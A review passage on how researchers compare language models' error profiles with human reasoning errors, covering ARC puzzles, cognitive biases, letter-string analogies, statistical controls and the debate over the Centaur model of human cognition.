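Richardson and colleagues study the mix of errors, Hou and colleagues the size of effects, and Kelly and colleagues how categories rank by accuracy. These measures can change in different directions as a model improves. Suppose a weak model makes 50 errors, ten of which are typical human fallacies, and a strong one makes ten, five of which are. The share of human-like errors has risen from 20% to 50%, but their number has halved. Neither the share nor the count shows whether the models do worst in the same categories as people.

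LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, found this kind of divergence within a single dataset of puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People solved 59.9% of the puzzles on a single attempt. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B solved 80.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved between 25.0% and 72.3%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do.

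LeGris and colleagues compared wrong answers by looking for short computer programs that would produce them. They started with a program for the correct rule, had a language model suggest small edits, and kept any edited program that output exactly the wrong answer someone had given. This worked for about half of the errors by people and by models. They then trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether an error was human. For the two model settings that were less accurate than people, the classifiers rated a person's error as more human than a model's 68% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the two settings that were more accurate than people, the figure was only 57% to 63%.

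By this measure, the more accurate models made errors more like people's, but their order of puzzle difficulty was no closer to the human order. The rank correlation between human and model success on individual puzzles was between 0.30 and 0.34 for every model and setting, even though accuracy ranged from 25% to 81%. Correlations between models were much higher, from 0.49 to 0.82.

Even the evidence on the make-up of errors is less clear than the classifier results suggest. Stronger models make fewer errors, which leaves less data for telling them apart from people. The most common error, for both people and models, was to apply the right operation using the wrong feature, for instance recolouring the rightmost shape when the rule calls for the least common one. This accounted for 45% of human errors, compared with 43% of GPT-OSS's errors on its lowest setting and 62% on its highest. By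 this measure the lowest setting was closest to people, although the human and model figures may not cover the same puzzles.

### Below and above human performance

Studies also disagree because they test different ranges of models. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, so researchers can check how well a model's word probabilities explain reading times. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) describe how this fit first improved as models became better at predicting the next word. From around 2022 it got worse, because the models could now predict words that surprise human readers.

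Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion words, whereas an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by the age of 12. A model can therefore predict "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace when many readers would not. It can also retrieve exact words from many pages earlier. A study would find that models become more humanlike as they improve if it tested only models from before the turning point, and less humanlike if it tested only later ones.

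In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a reversal in 258 experiments on common sense, with 50 models released up to April 2026. Many of the experiments have no correct answer, such as those in which participants judge how much blame someone deserves. Wu and colleagues measured fit as the squared correlation between average human and model responses. On text-only experiments, fit rose with model size among open-weight models (r = 0.81). The best model reached 0.59, far below the estimated 0.93 for agreement between groups of people.

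They also asked whether the fit was low because models had become better than people. Only 11 experiments reported human accuracy, which averaged 79%, compared with 73% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini fitted people's responses better in experiments where it was more accurate relative to them (r = 0.72, interval 0.19 to 0.93). This is evidence against the idea that accuracy makes models less human on such tasks. But Gemini was on average slightly less accurate than people, so the comparison mostly covers the range where one would expect progress to bring a model closer to them.

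Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had more than 20 models estimate how hard exam questions would be for students. Larger models were not reliably better at this, and models tended to agree with one another instead of with the students. High accuracy often made the estimates worse, even when the researchers prompted a model to imagine being a weaker student. The study tested models' estimates of human difficulty rather than their own errors, but the results fit the pattern in the ARC puzzles, where models also agreed more with one another than with people.

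### What remains to compare in the newest models

Many of the best-known human errors have disappeared from recent models. Hagendorff and colleagues reported in 2023 that the intuitive mistakes of earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) likewise found that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors seen in earlier studies that used classic tests of human bias. But these tests are famous, so a model may have learned the answers from discussions of them.

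Other biases remain, but they do not always match human ones. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter. For example, one version might contain an irrelevant number, or "anchor". People tend to move their estimates towards such a number, and so did the models. Of the other five biases, one was absent and four were the reverse of the human bias in all seven models. With five decisions per bias, however, this reversal was reliable only for framing, the effect of describing the same options as gains or as losses. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased than similar models that did not.

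This design still works when a model outperforms people, because it measures how much an answer shifts, whether or not the answer is wrong. Comparing error profiles does require errors, but a model can be more accurate than people and still make enough of them. Qwen3.5-27B was about 20 points more accurate than people on the ARC puzzles, but it still got 19% wrong, which was enough to show that it struggled with different puzzles than people did.

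The strongest models make few errors to compare with people's. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly, so it missed about 12 of the 544 questions, spread over 20 categories. Asking each question several times hardly helps, because the model nearly always fails the same ones. It solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four attempts and 97.5% on all four. With so few errors, a low profile correlation would be weak evidence that the model errs differently from people, because accuracy near 100% varies little between categories.

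Harder questions would produce more errors to compare, but they would help only up to the point where people begin to guess. Researchers could instead compare graded measures, such as how long a model reasons before it answers, as was done with DeepSeek-R1 on the everyday problems. High accuracy can also be informative. If a model makes no errors in a category where many people fail, as happened with the largest models in the go/no-go task, whatever causes the human errors does not affect the model under those conditions.

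## Other explanations of a matching error profile

A model and a group of people can make more errors in the same categories even if they solve the problems differently. The match may come from the task itself, the wording of the items, human errors in the model's training text, or data contamination. Researchers can check for each of these.

### Difficulty built into the task

Some problems are harder than others for almost any solver. Suppose a solver gets each step right 95% of the time. On problems with one, two, four and eight steps, it will score about 95%, 90%, 81% and 66%. A second solver that uses a different method and gets each step right 98% of the time will score about 98%, 96%, 92% and 85%. Their profile correlation is above 0.99, but it reflects only the length of the problems.

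To check for this, researchers can run simple baseline solvers on the same categories. In the abstract-pattern task, a program could always answer with the icon four places before the gap. It would solve every item in the four patterns that repeat a group of four icons, such as ABBCABBC, and none in the other four. If people scored about 90% on each of the repeated patterns and 75% on each of the others, the program's correlation with them would be close to 1, even though it doesn't infer any rules. A language model's correlation of 0.75 would then be unimpressive. The human data are public, so anyone can measure the program's actual correlation with people.

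The order of the items can also produce agreement. Geirhos and colleagues point out that people may make more errors late in an experiment, when they are tired. If everyone gets the categories in the same order, the last ones will seem hard, and a model that receives all the items in one long prompt might also do worse near the end. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant. Giving a model each item in a separate prompt avoids the problem.

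### Surface features of the wording

People and models may both do better on items with common words or short sentences. A *partial correlation* estimates how much of the match would remain if the categories did not differ in such a feature. Write *r_hm* for the profile correlation, and *r_hf* and *r_mf* for the correlations of the feature with human and model accuracy. Then

partial r = (r_hm − r_hf r_mf) / √[(1 − r_hf²)(1 − r_mf²)]

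If the model and human profiles correlate at 0.80 across eight categories, and each correlates at 0.85 with word frequency, their partial correlation controlling for frequency is 0.28. Its 95% interval runs from about -0.60 to 0.85, which is too wide to tell whether the profiles still match once frequency is accounted for.

A regression over single items has far more data than a correlation across categories. Studdiford and Lupyan predicted human accuracy on their 433 everyday problems from the logit differences of 42 models. They then added two measures of the wording: how common its three-word sequences are, and how improbable the text is according to GPT-2, a small early model. Before they added these measures, human accuracy in their reference category was 5.0 points higher for each standard deviation increase in a model's logit difference. Afterward, it was 4.9 points higher. By these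 measures, common phrasing explains almost none of the match.

Both measures are crude because they reduce a whole problem to one number, which may miss the single association that matters, such as the one between soup and stoves. In the abstract-pattern task, the feature to control for is visual complexity. Pinier and colleagues suggest comparing patterns with the same number of different icons.

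Controls can also remove too much. If people and a model both judge an answer partly by how familiar it sounds, correcting for familiarity removes a real similarity between them. It is best to report the correlation both with and without the correction.

### Human errors in the training text

Human mistakes in the training text could also produce a match. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) predicted one such effect before testing for it. They thought a model trained on human writing would acquire human expectations about the world, and that these would bias its logical judgments as they bias people's.

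One study tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on problems with the same logical form but different content. The conclusion could agree with common knowledge, contradict it, or consist of invented words. One type of problem required the model to complete statements like "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are smaller than seas". Without solved examples in the prompt, Chinchilla did better than chance only when the content agreed with common knowledge. It also showed belief bias, tending to accept syllogisms with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

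The prediction was correct, but it doesn't show that people and models share a process. They could acquire similar expectations, people partly from experience and models from text, and then use them differently. Arguments with invented words are a useful control because neither people nor models have expectations about the conclusion. Chinchilla tended to call these arguments valid too. If people accept them less often, then people and models differ in a way that wouldn't show up with believable arguments.

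Another control is to use problems with few precedents in writing. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* compares questions about which objects belong together, such as a ruler and a compass, with questions about which unusual object could serve as a tool to solve a problem. The models, now old, were nearly as good as people at the first kind but worse at the second. GPT-4 scored 83.3% on the first and 75.9% on the second, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 73.1% and 58.9%. If a model matches the human profile only on familiar problems, imitation is the more likely explanation. The risk of imitation is greatest for models trained directly on people's answers to such tests.

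The most direct control would be to train two copies of a model, one on text without any examples or discussion of a particular fallacy, and test whether both commit it. This would be expensive for a large model.

### Contaminated items and participants

If a model has seen the test items during training, it may know some answers without solving the problems. Its error profile will then partly reflect which categories people discuss online. This could raise the correlation if people write most about the problems they find easy, or lower it if they write most about famous puzzles that people usually get wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new items. Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy on published and new items from the same category. Much higher accuracy on the published items suggests that the model remembers them.

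When participants copy a model's answers, the human profile always moves towards that model's. Suppose the true human profile has no correlation with a model's, but one participant in five copies that model's answers. The measured correlation will be about 0.24 if the model's accuracies vary as much across categories as people's do, and about 0.45 if they vary twice as much. The safest control is to test people in person, as Pinier and colleagues did, because participants then have little opportunity to consult a chatbot.

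### Unequal conditions can hide a similarity

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, since a model and people may differ on a test only because the test treats them differently. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to this problem, between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. Babies may drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall.

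A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers therefore tried to teach one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which is much better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, and illustrates them with image recognition:

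- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made the networks view pictures through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look more like a dog to people.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Networks label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same kind of labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
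- **Adapt the task to each.** People recognize objects in small pieces of a picture until the pieces shrink below a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but they also failed suddenly when researchers used pieces selected for networks.

Tests of language models often adapt the task too. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compares models with adults and children aged seven to nine on letter puzzles. The people saw Greek letters, while the models received the letters' names ("alpha", "beta") because the models could list the alphabet in that form.

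Unequal conditions distort an error profile most when they affect some categories more than others, as disappearing words probably do in the reading test. But one can blame almost any mismatch on an unidentified constraint. Firestone's examples are convincing because the difference shrank when researchers changed the constraint. He also describes a difference that seems to remain under fair testing. Nine image networks scored at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Neither sharper human vision nor a restricted choice of answers explains this result.

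Researchers can also judge machines unfairly by overestimating people, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Comparing a model only with an answer key encourages this bias, because people often score well below 100% themselves.

### Letter strings with altered alphabets

A dispute over analogies shows how hard it can be to tell a lack of competence from an unfair test. In a letter-string analogy, "abcd" changes to "abce", and the solver must change "ijkl" in the same way, to "ijkm". In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, questioned whether GPT-3 was reasoning or reciting its training data, and tested it on variants it was less likely to have seen, including some with a shuffled alphabet.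 In an alphabet that begins "x y l k w b f z t n", "bfzt" changes to "bfzn" because n comes after t.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave people and three GPT models analogy problems that used alphabets with 2 to 20 letters out of place, or "alphabets" of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75.4% over all the alphabets, and their accuracy stayed fairly constant from one alphabet to another. GPT-4 averaged 45.2% and did much worse on the altered alphabets, especially the symbols.

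In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that these problems require counting positions in a list, which language models do badly. GPT-4 identified the distance between two letters of a shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time. It solved 21.7% of the analogies on its own, but did about as well as people when it could write and run code to find each letter's position. When Webb and colleagues told the code-running version not to use code, its accuracy was 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code.

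Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting, because a solver only has to know which letter comes next in the given alphabet. GPT-4 almost always knew this. For letters that had moved, it named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one 97% of the time. These results are compatible with those of Webb and colleagues, since a model might be able to identify a neighbouring letter but not count the distance between two letters. But they make difficulty with counting a less complete explanation of errors on problems that involve only neighbouring letters.

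Counting also can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one entry missing, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's went from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it apparently understood the format, and its earlier success must have depended partly on the usual layout. Trouble with counting hid some of GPT-4's ability on the altered alphabets, but its reasoning was still less robust than people's.

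Not all newer models struggle with altered alphabets. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five models on six kinds of problem in one shuffled alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99.17% of the problems that used neighbouring letters and 97.33% of those with letters two places apart. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 58.67% and 29.50%. In the earlier experiment by Webb and colleagues, people averaged 51.5% on problems with letters two places apart.

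All five models did worse with the larger interval. In the 2024 preprint of their reply, Webb and colleagues reported the same pattern for people and for GPT-4 without code. This agreement is weak evidence of a shared strategy, because finding a letter two places away probably takes an extra step for any solver. The types of error are more informative. About 38% of GPT-4's errors followed a valid but less abstract rule, compared with 39% of human errors. However, the human figure comes from Lewis and Mitchell's experiment, which used different problems.

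### How much a high correlation should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should affect belief in a shared strategy:

odds after = odds before × P(result | shared strategy) / P(result | no shared strategy)

The fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a high correlation between error profiles has a probability of 0.9 if a model and people share a strategy, and 0.6 if they don't, since task difficulty or similar causes can also produce one. A high correlation then multiplies the odds of a shared strategy by only 1.5. If researchers instead choose categories for which rival explanations predict different profiles, the probabilities might become 0.8 and 0.1, and a high correlation would multiply the odds by eight. These probabilities are invented, as is the 20% probability of a shared strategy (odds of 1 to 4) that the table starts from.

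| | Ordinary categories | Categories that separate the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a high correlation | 1.5 | 8 |
| Probability of a shared strategy after a high correlation | 27% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio of a low correlation | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Probability of a shared strategy after a low correlation | 6% | 5% |

With ordinary categories, a low correlation is much stronger evidence against a shared strategy than a high one is for it. A low correlation would be rare if the model and humans shared a strategy, so finding one divides the odds of a shared strategy by four.

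Three high correlations on the ordinary test would multiply the odds by 1.5 three times, or about 3.4 in all, only if the results were independent under each hypothesis. If task difficulty caused the first match, it will probably cause the next two as well, so each repeat adds less evidence than the first test.

### When similar errors are not necessary

A low correlation is strong evidence against a shared strategy only if a shared strategy would normally produce similar errors. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They are right that similar errors are not sufficient, but they also describe a kappa above zero as meaning "similar strategies". By their own argument, it shows only that errors coincide more often than expected by chance.

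For a shared procedure to produce matching error profiles, the errors must be systematic rather than random slips, and both solvers must have similar resources. With a limit of 20,000 comparisons, the simple version of Quicksort failed only on ordered lists. With a limit of 5,000 it would fail on shuffled lists too, and with 500,000 it would fail on neither, so the same procedure has three error profiles. Likewise, a language model with a larger working memory than people could use a human procedure without failing where people do.

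Solvers that use the same method also need similar knowledge to make similar errors. Two translators may use the same method with different dictionaries, and each will make mistakes where their own dictionary is wrong. A model that has read far more than any person, but has never handled an object, could make different errors from people on questions about everyday events even if it used the same method.

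A mismatch therefore shows that people and the model differ in strategy, differ in knowledge or resources, or make errors that aren't systematic. Researchers have to test the last two possibilities separately before they can attribute the mismatch to strategy. Geirhos and colleagues go too far when they write that zero error consistency implies different strategies. Conversely, people and models may make the same errors because they share a limit. Someone who knows English grammar well can still get lost in a sentence with three nested clauses, and a model with a small memory might fail on the same sentence while using different rules.

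### Designs that separate the explanations

A prediction made in advance is more convincing than a correlation found afterwards, because researchers can't adjust the categories or the scoring to fit the human data. They could publish a model's error profile on new categories, along with those of several baseline solvers, before testing people. The prediction should also be specific. Dasgupta and colleagues predicted only the direction of an effect already known in people, so the prediction's success is consistent with many explanations.

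Altering the problems can help show whether a model matches human errors because it memorized them. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tests seven models on 12 tasks, most of them classic problems that people often get wrong, and includes versions presented in a way that makes them easier for people. A model that has memorized the typical wrong answer might give it to both versions, while one with human difficulties should improve where people do. Researchers need to test people on the new versions too, because a drop in a model's accuracy might otherwise look like a weakness specific to machines. When Lewis and Mitchell reworded 18 story analogies, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%.

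The most useful categories are those for which theories predict different results. Dasgupta and colleagues wrote some for the Wason selection task, in which a solver decides which cards to turn over to check a rule. People do much better with a realistic rule, such as one about the legal drinking age, than with an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers. The researchers added rules that combine realistic parts in a senseless way, for example that passengers travelling outside the US must have a medical degree. These rules should be nearly as easy as the realistic ones if familiar words explain the advantage, but harder if the connection between the parts has to make sense.

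The eight abstract patterns separate the explanations less well. The four that repeat a group of four icons have two or three different icons, and the other four have four or five. A solver that copies the icon four places back would therefore do best on the same patterns as one that struggles with many different icons. Adding two patterns would separate these explanations. Copying solves ABCDABCD, which has four different icons, but gives the wrong answer on AABBBBAA, which has only two. If people and a model both found ABCDABCD easier, the number of icons could not explain their agreement, and if both found AABBBBAA easier, copying could not explain it.

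## Whether a model that errs like people explains human reasoning

Even if a language model's error profile still matches the human one after all these controls, the match doesn't show why people make those errors. Cognitive scientists disagree about how far a match in behaviour counts towards an explanation. Much of the recent dispute concerns Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychological experiments.

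### How Centaur predicts people

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe building Centaur from Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They rewrote 160 existing experiments as text, which gave them 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what happened on every trial and what the participant chose. The team then *fine-tuned* Llama (continued its training) on these transcripts. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained about 105 million extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. The training scored the model only on how well it predicted the participants' choices.

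Binz and colleagues measured fit by the *negative log-likelihood*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made, averaged over all choices. Lower values mean a better fit. An average of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64%. The table shows the published averages converted to probabilities in this way. The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists wrote for particular tasks, for example to describe how people learn from rewards.

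| Test | Centaur (%) | Llama (%) | Cognitive models (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, experiments used in training | 64 | 56 | 57 | varies |
| Treasure hunt with a new story | 60 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| Slot machines, three instead of two | 66 | 54 | 38 | 33 |
| Logical reasoning | 19 | 15 | none | see below |

For the first row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur outperformed the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments for which they had such a model. The other rows come from experiments that were not in the training data. The training data included a treasure hunt with spaceships but not the same game with magic carpets, and choices between two slot machines, or more than three, but not exactly three.

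The logical reasoning test is the most relevant to error profiles because its questions have correct answers. According to The New York Times (2025), Centaur tended to get right the questions that people got right and to fail on those that people found hard. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five options. If the experiment kept that format and recorded only the answers, the published fit shows that Centaur predicted people's answers better than Llama did, but no better than giving each option a probability of 20%.

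Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play some games by itself, using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In the treasure hunt (the two-step task), a player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. The player then picks one of the planet's two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Some people choose a ship again if it led to treasure. Others consider where each ship usually flies, so if a ship finds treasure after an unusual flight, they switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet. Some people mix the two approaches. Centaur's simulated players showed the same range of approaches, including the simpler, less successful one.

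### The case for prediction

Binz and colleagues argue that psychology has good theories of single abilities but none of the mind as a whole. A theory of how people choose between gambles, for example, doesn't explain how they plan or explore. Binz and colleagues consider a single model that predicts behaviour in many kinds of experiment a first step towards a unified theory, but not the theory itself.

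Matching human behaviour across many tasks should also rule out more candidate explanations of human reasoning than matching it closely on one task. Many different procedures can reproduce behaviour in one simple laboratory task, and most of them would be useless for anything else. Fewer could handle hundreds of tasks and still make errors where people do.

Binz and colleagues also show how Centaur, a model that nobody fully understands, can help researchers find an explanation that people can understand. In an earlier experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who differed in reliability, had rated them positively. Binz and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to generate a possible explanation from the data. It was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as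 a formula, this explanation fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. It scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5 on a measure that penalizes extra parameters, where lower is better.

Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the new formula did not. In all of these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, while the two least reliable experts like product B. The formula always favours B, but some people choose A. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting the ratings and following the best expert. The revised formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and anyone can read how it works.

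Binz and colleagues used the predictive model to find that they had missed something and where to look, which is a real use for such a model. Their theoretical conclusion is less secure. They say that people combine two simple rules instead of following a "weighted-additive" strategy, which gives every expert a fixed weight and adds up the weights. But averaging the scores from the two rules also gives every expert a fixed weight. If both rules count equally, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, compared with 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the weighted-additive model they rejected. If they combined the rules this way, the two accounts differ only in their weights. They also refined the formula on the same people whose choices they used to judge it, so it still needs a test on new participants.

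In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), Loo, Pavlick and Feiman used an experiment in which people see sets of shapes and work out which ones fit a hidden rule, such as "blue or circular". Language models fitted people's responses at least as well as the previous best models of the task, which were Bayesian models that build rules from logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not". The language models also made different predictions about which rules people infer, so they were probably not just carrying out the Bayesian procedure in another form. The researchers conclude that language models may offer a new theory of how people represent logical concepts. The different predictions are more useful for testing that theory than the good fit, because new experiments can show which predictions are right.

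### Same answers and same process

The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a program can be equivalent to a person. They are *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also reach those outputs by the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. Mergesort and Quicksort are weakly equivalent if both have time to finish.

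Processing time can help distinguish between methods that give the same answers. For example, two children might add by counting on their fingers. One starts from the first number and counts up by the second, so 3 + 5 takes five steps and 5 + 3 takes three. The other starts from the larger number and needs three steps for both. Their answers are identical, but the first child is slower on 3 + 5. Pylyshyn wanted evidence about the relative time that problems take and the intermediate stages of solving them before calling a program a model of how someone thinks.

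A model that reproduced all of a person's answers, right and wrong, could still be only weakly equivalent to that person, meaning that it reached the same answers by a different procedure. But errors can narrow the range of possible procedures. Suppose one child adds 3 + 5 by counting up five from 3, and another by counting up three from 5. If both lose count after four steps, only the first will get the sum wrong. An error profile is therefore better evidence about process than overall accuracy. Like any other behaviour, it is evidence because some procedures would have produced a different result.

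Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, accuse Centaur's supporters of an "ascription fallacy". The fallacy is to conclude that a machine works like people because it performs like them, and then to explain its outputs with the theory that explains human behaviour. In the treasure hunt, for example, psychologists explain people's choices as the result of learning from reward and planning. Centaur's choices follow the same statistical pattern, but this doesn't show that anything in Centaur learns or plans as those theories describe.

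In *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story, Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, uses clocks to argue that similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms. An analogue clock and a digital one show the same time but have little in common inside.

Binz and colleagues also offer evidence beyond people's choices, including a test of whether Centaur could predict how long people took to choose. People generally respond more slowly when they are less certain, so the researchers predicted response times from how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options. A statistical model using Centaur's probabilities explained 87% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% using Llama's and 77% using the cognitive models'.

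This isn't the evidence that Pylyshyn asked for. As Da Pelo and colleagues point out, the uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that Centaur learned to match to human choices, so it adds no independent information about processing. Centaur's computing time depends on the hardware, not on how hard a person would find the trial. Relying on the uncertainty is like predicting that the two children will both be slow on a problem because both often get it wrong, without counting the steps either child takes.

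The brain evidence has a similar weakness. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues had ordinary chatbots write down activity levels for 14 brain regions, and these correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. But Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbots could score well by copying the overall pattern, because the instructions included a typical set of levels. The experiment shows that a high correlation across brain regions can arise without any similarity in how a system makes its choices, though it doesn't explain Centaur's result, which came from a different method.

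### A fit that could have failed

A good fit to data supports a theory only if the theory could have fitted badly. In *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that readers also need to know which results the theory could not have fitted, whether the data are precise enough to rule those results out, and whether any of those results were plausible. Roberts and Pashler could find no theory in psychology that had been supported mainly by good fits and had gone on to produce clear progress.

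Suppose a researcher adjusts a model until its error profile correlates with the human one at 0.95 over eight categories. If the same kind of adjustment could have produced 0.95 with the human profile reversed, so that the categories people find hardest became the easiest, the correlation reflects the model's flexibility and is no evidence about how people reason.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, think Centaur is in this position. Serious theories of memory and learning all rule out certain results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, or memories becoming easier to recall as time passes. Orr and colleagues expect Centaur could reproduce such results as easily as the real ones, because its method can learn almost any regular pattern. They also ask what we would have learned if Centaur had predicted people no better than chance. The fault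 could have been in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the architecture or any of 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about the mind.

The finished model has to be considered separately from the method of making it. Once training ends, Centaur's parameters are fixed and its predictions can be wrong. According to the *Science* story, Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people usually manage about seven. It would also give a response time of one millisecond if prompted to. Centaur fails these tests badly, but it's hard to say which idea about human memory the failures disprove. The obvious remedy would be to train it on more digit-recall data, which wouldn't change any theory.

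Researchers could test how flexible the method is by altering the human data, for instance by swapping the results for long and short lists, and fine-tuning Llama again. If the new model fitted the false data as well as Centaur fits the real data, Centaur's fit would be no evidence about why human memory works as it does. If the new model fitted much worse, or needed far more examples, Llama would already have some bias towards human behaviour, which would be worth investigating.

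On this point, the profile correlations of ordinary language models are stronger evidence than Centaur's fit. Nobody adjusted Gemma-4-12b to match people's answers on the everyday problems about soup and stoves, so its order of difficulty could easily have differed from theirs. The match was close, but the test was narrower than Centaur's, with 22 combinations of category and question form instead of 160 experiments.

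### What Centaur's lead depends on

Centaur predicts people's choices better than cognitive models do, but in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that much of this advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices rather than from the tasks. Centaur still beat cognitive models when the researchers removed the task altogether, but it fell behind them in other tests where the researchers removed the person's earlier choices.

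The way Binz and colleagues set up the comparison helps explain Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models. Centaur's input includes everything a participant has done so far, so its predictions can adjust to personal habits during the session. The cognitive models used one set of parameters for everybody. Suppose half of the participants press J on 90% of trials whatever happens, and the other half press K on 90%. A formula with a single fixed preference for everyone can do no better than give each key a 50% probability, for a negative log-likelihood of 0.69. A model that adjusts to each person's habit soon gets close to 0.33, even with no information about the task. Many real cognitive models respond to earlier choices and rewards, so their handicap is smaller than in this example, but it would still be fairer to let their parameters adapt to each person during the session.

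Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the test further on the four tasks where Centaur fits people best. They changed the text that Centaur received in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained.

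Centaur predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced, and on two tasks when it was given only the choices. All three changes made its predictions significantly worse, so it does use text other than the choices. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand the instructions.

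The instruction to output J has attracted the most attention, and some reports have misreported it. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* says Centaur was told to choose option A but kept choosing the correct answers. Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted human choices, not how many answers were correct.

This test is also the least convincing of the three. Centaur learned to predict a participant's next choice from a transcript. If a transcript begins with an instruction to press J every time, and the participant then presses other keys for twenty trials, the sensible prediction is that they will keep ignoring the instruction. A person who fully understood the instruction would predict the same. A better test would give Centaur the instruction before it had seen any choices, let it make its own choices, and compare them with those of real participants given the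 same instruction.

The test with only the choices doesn't have this problem. On two of four tasks, a list of someone's past key presses was enough to beat the cognitive model, so beating that model on those tasks is not evidence of having captured how people do them. Liu and Ding did not test new people on unfamiliar experiments, where Centaur also did well. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the wider programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof has shifted. Centaur's developers had not responded to Live Science's questions about the findings when it published its article.

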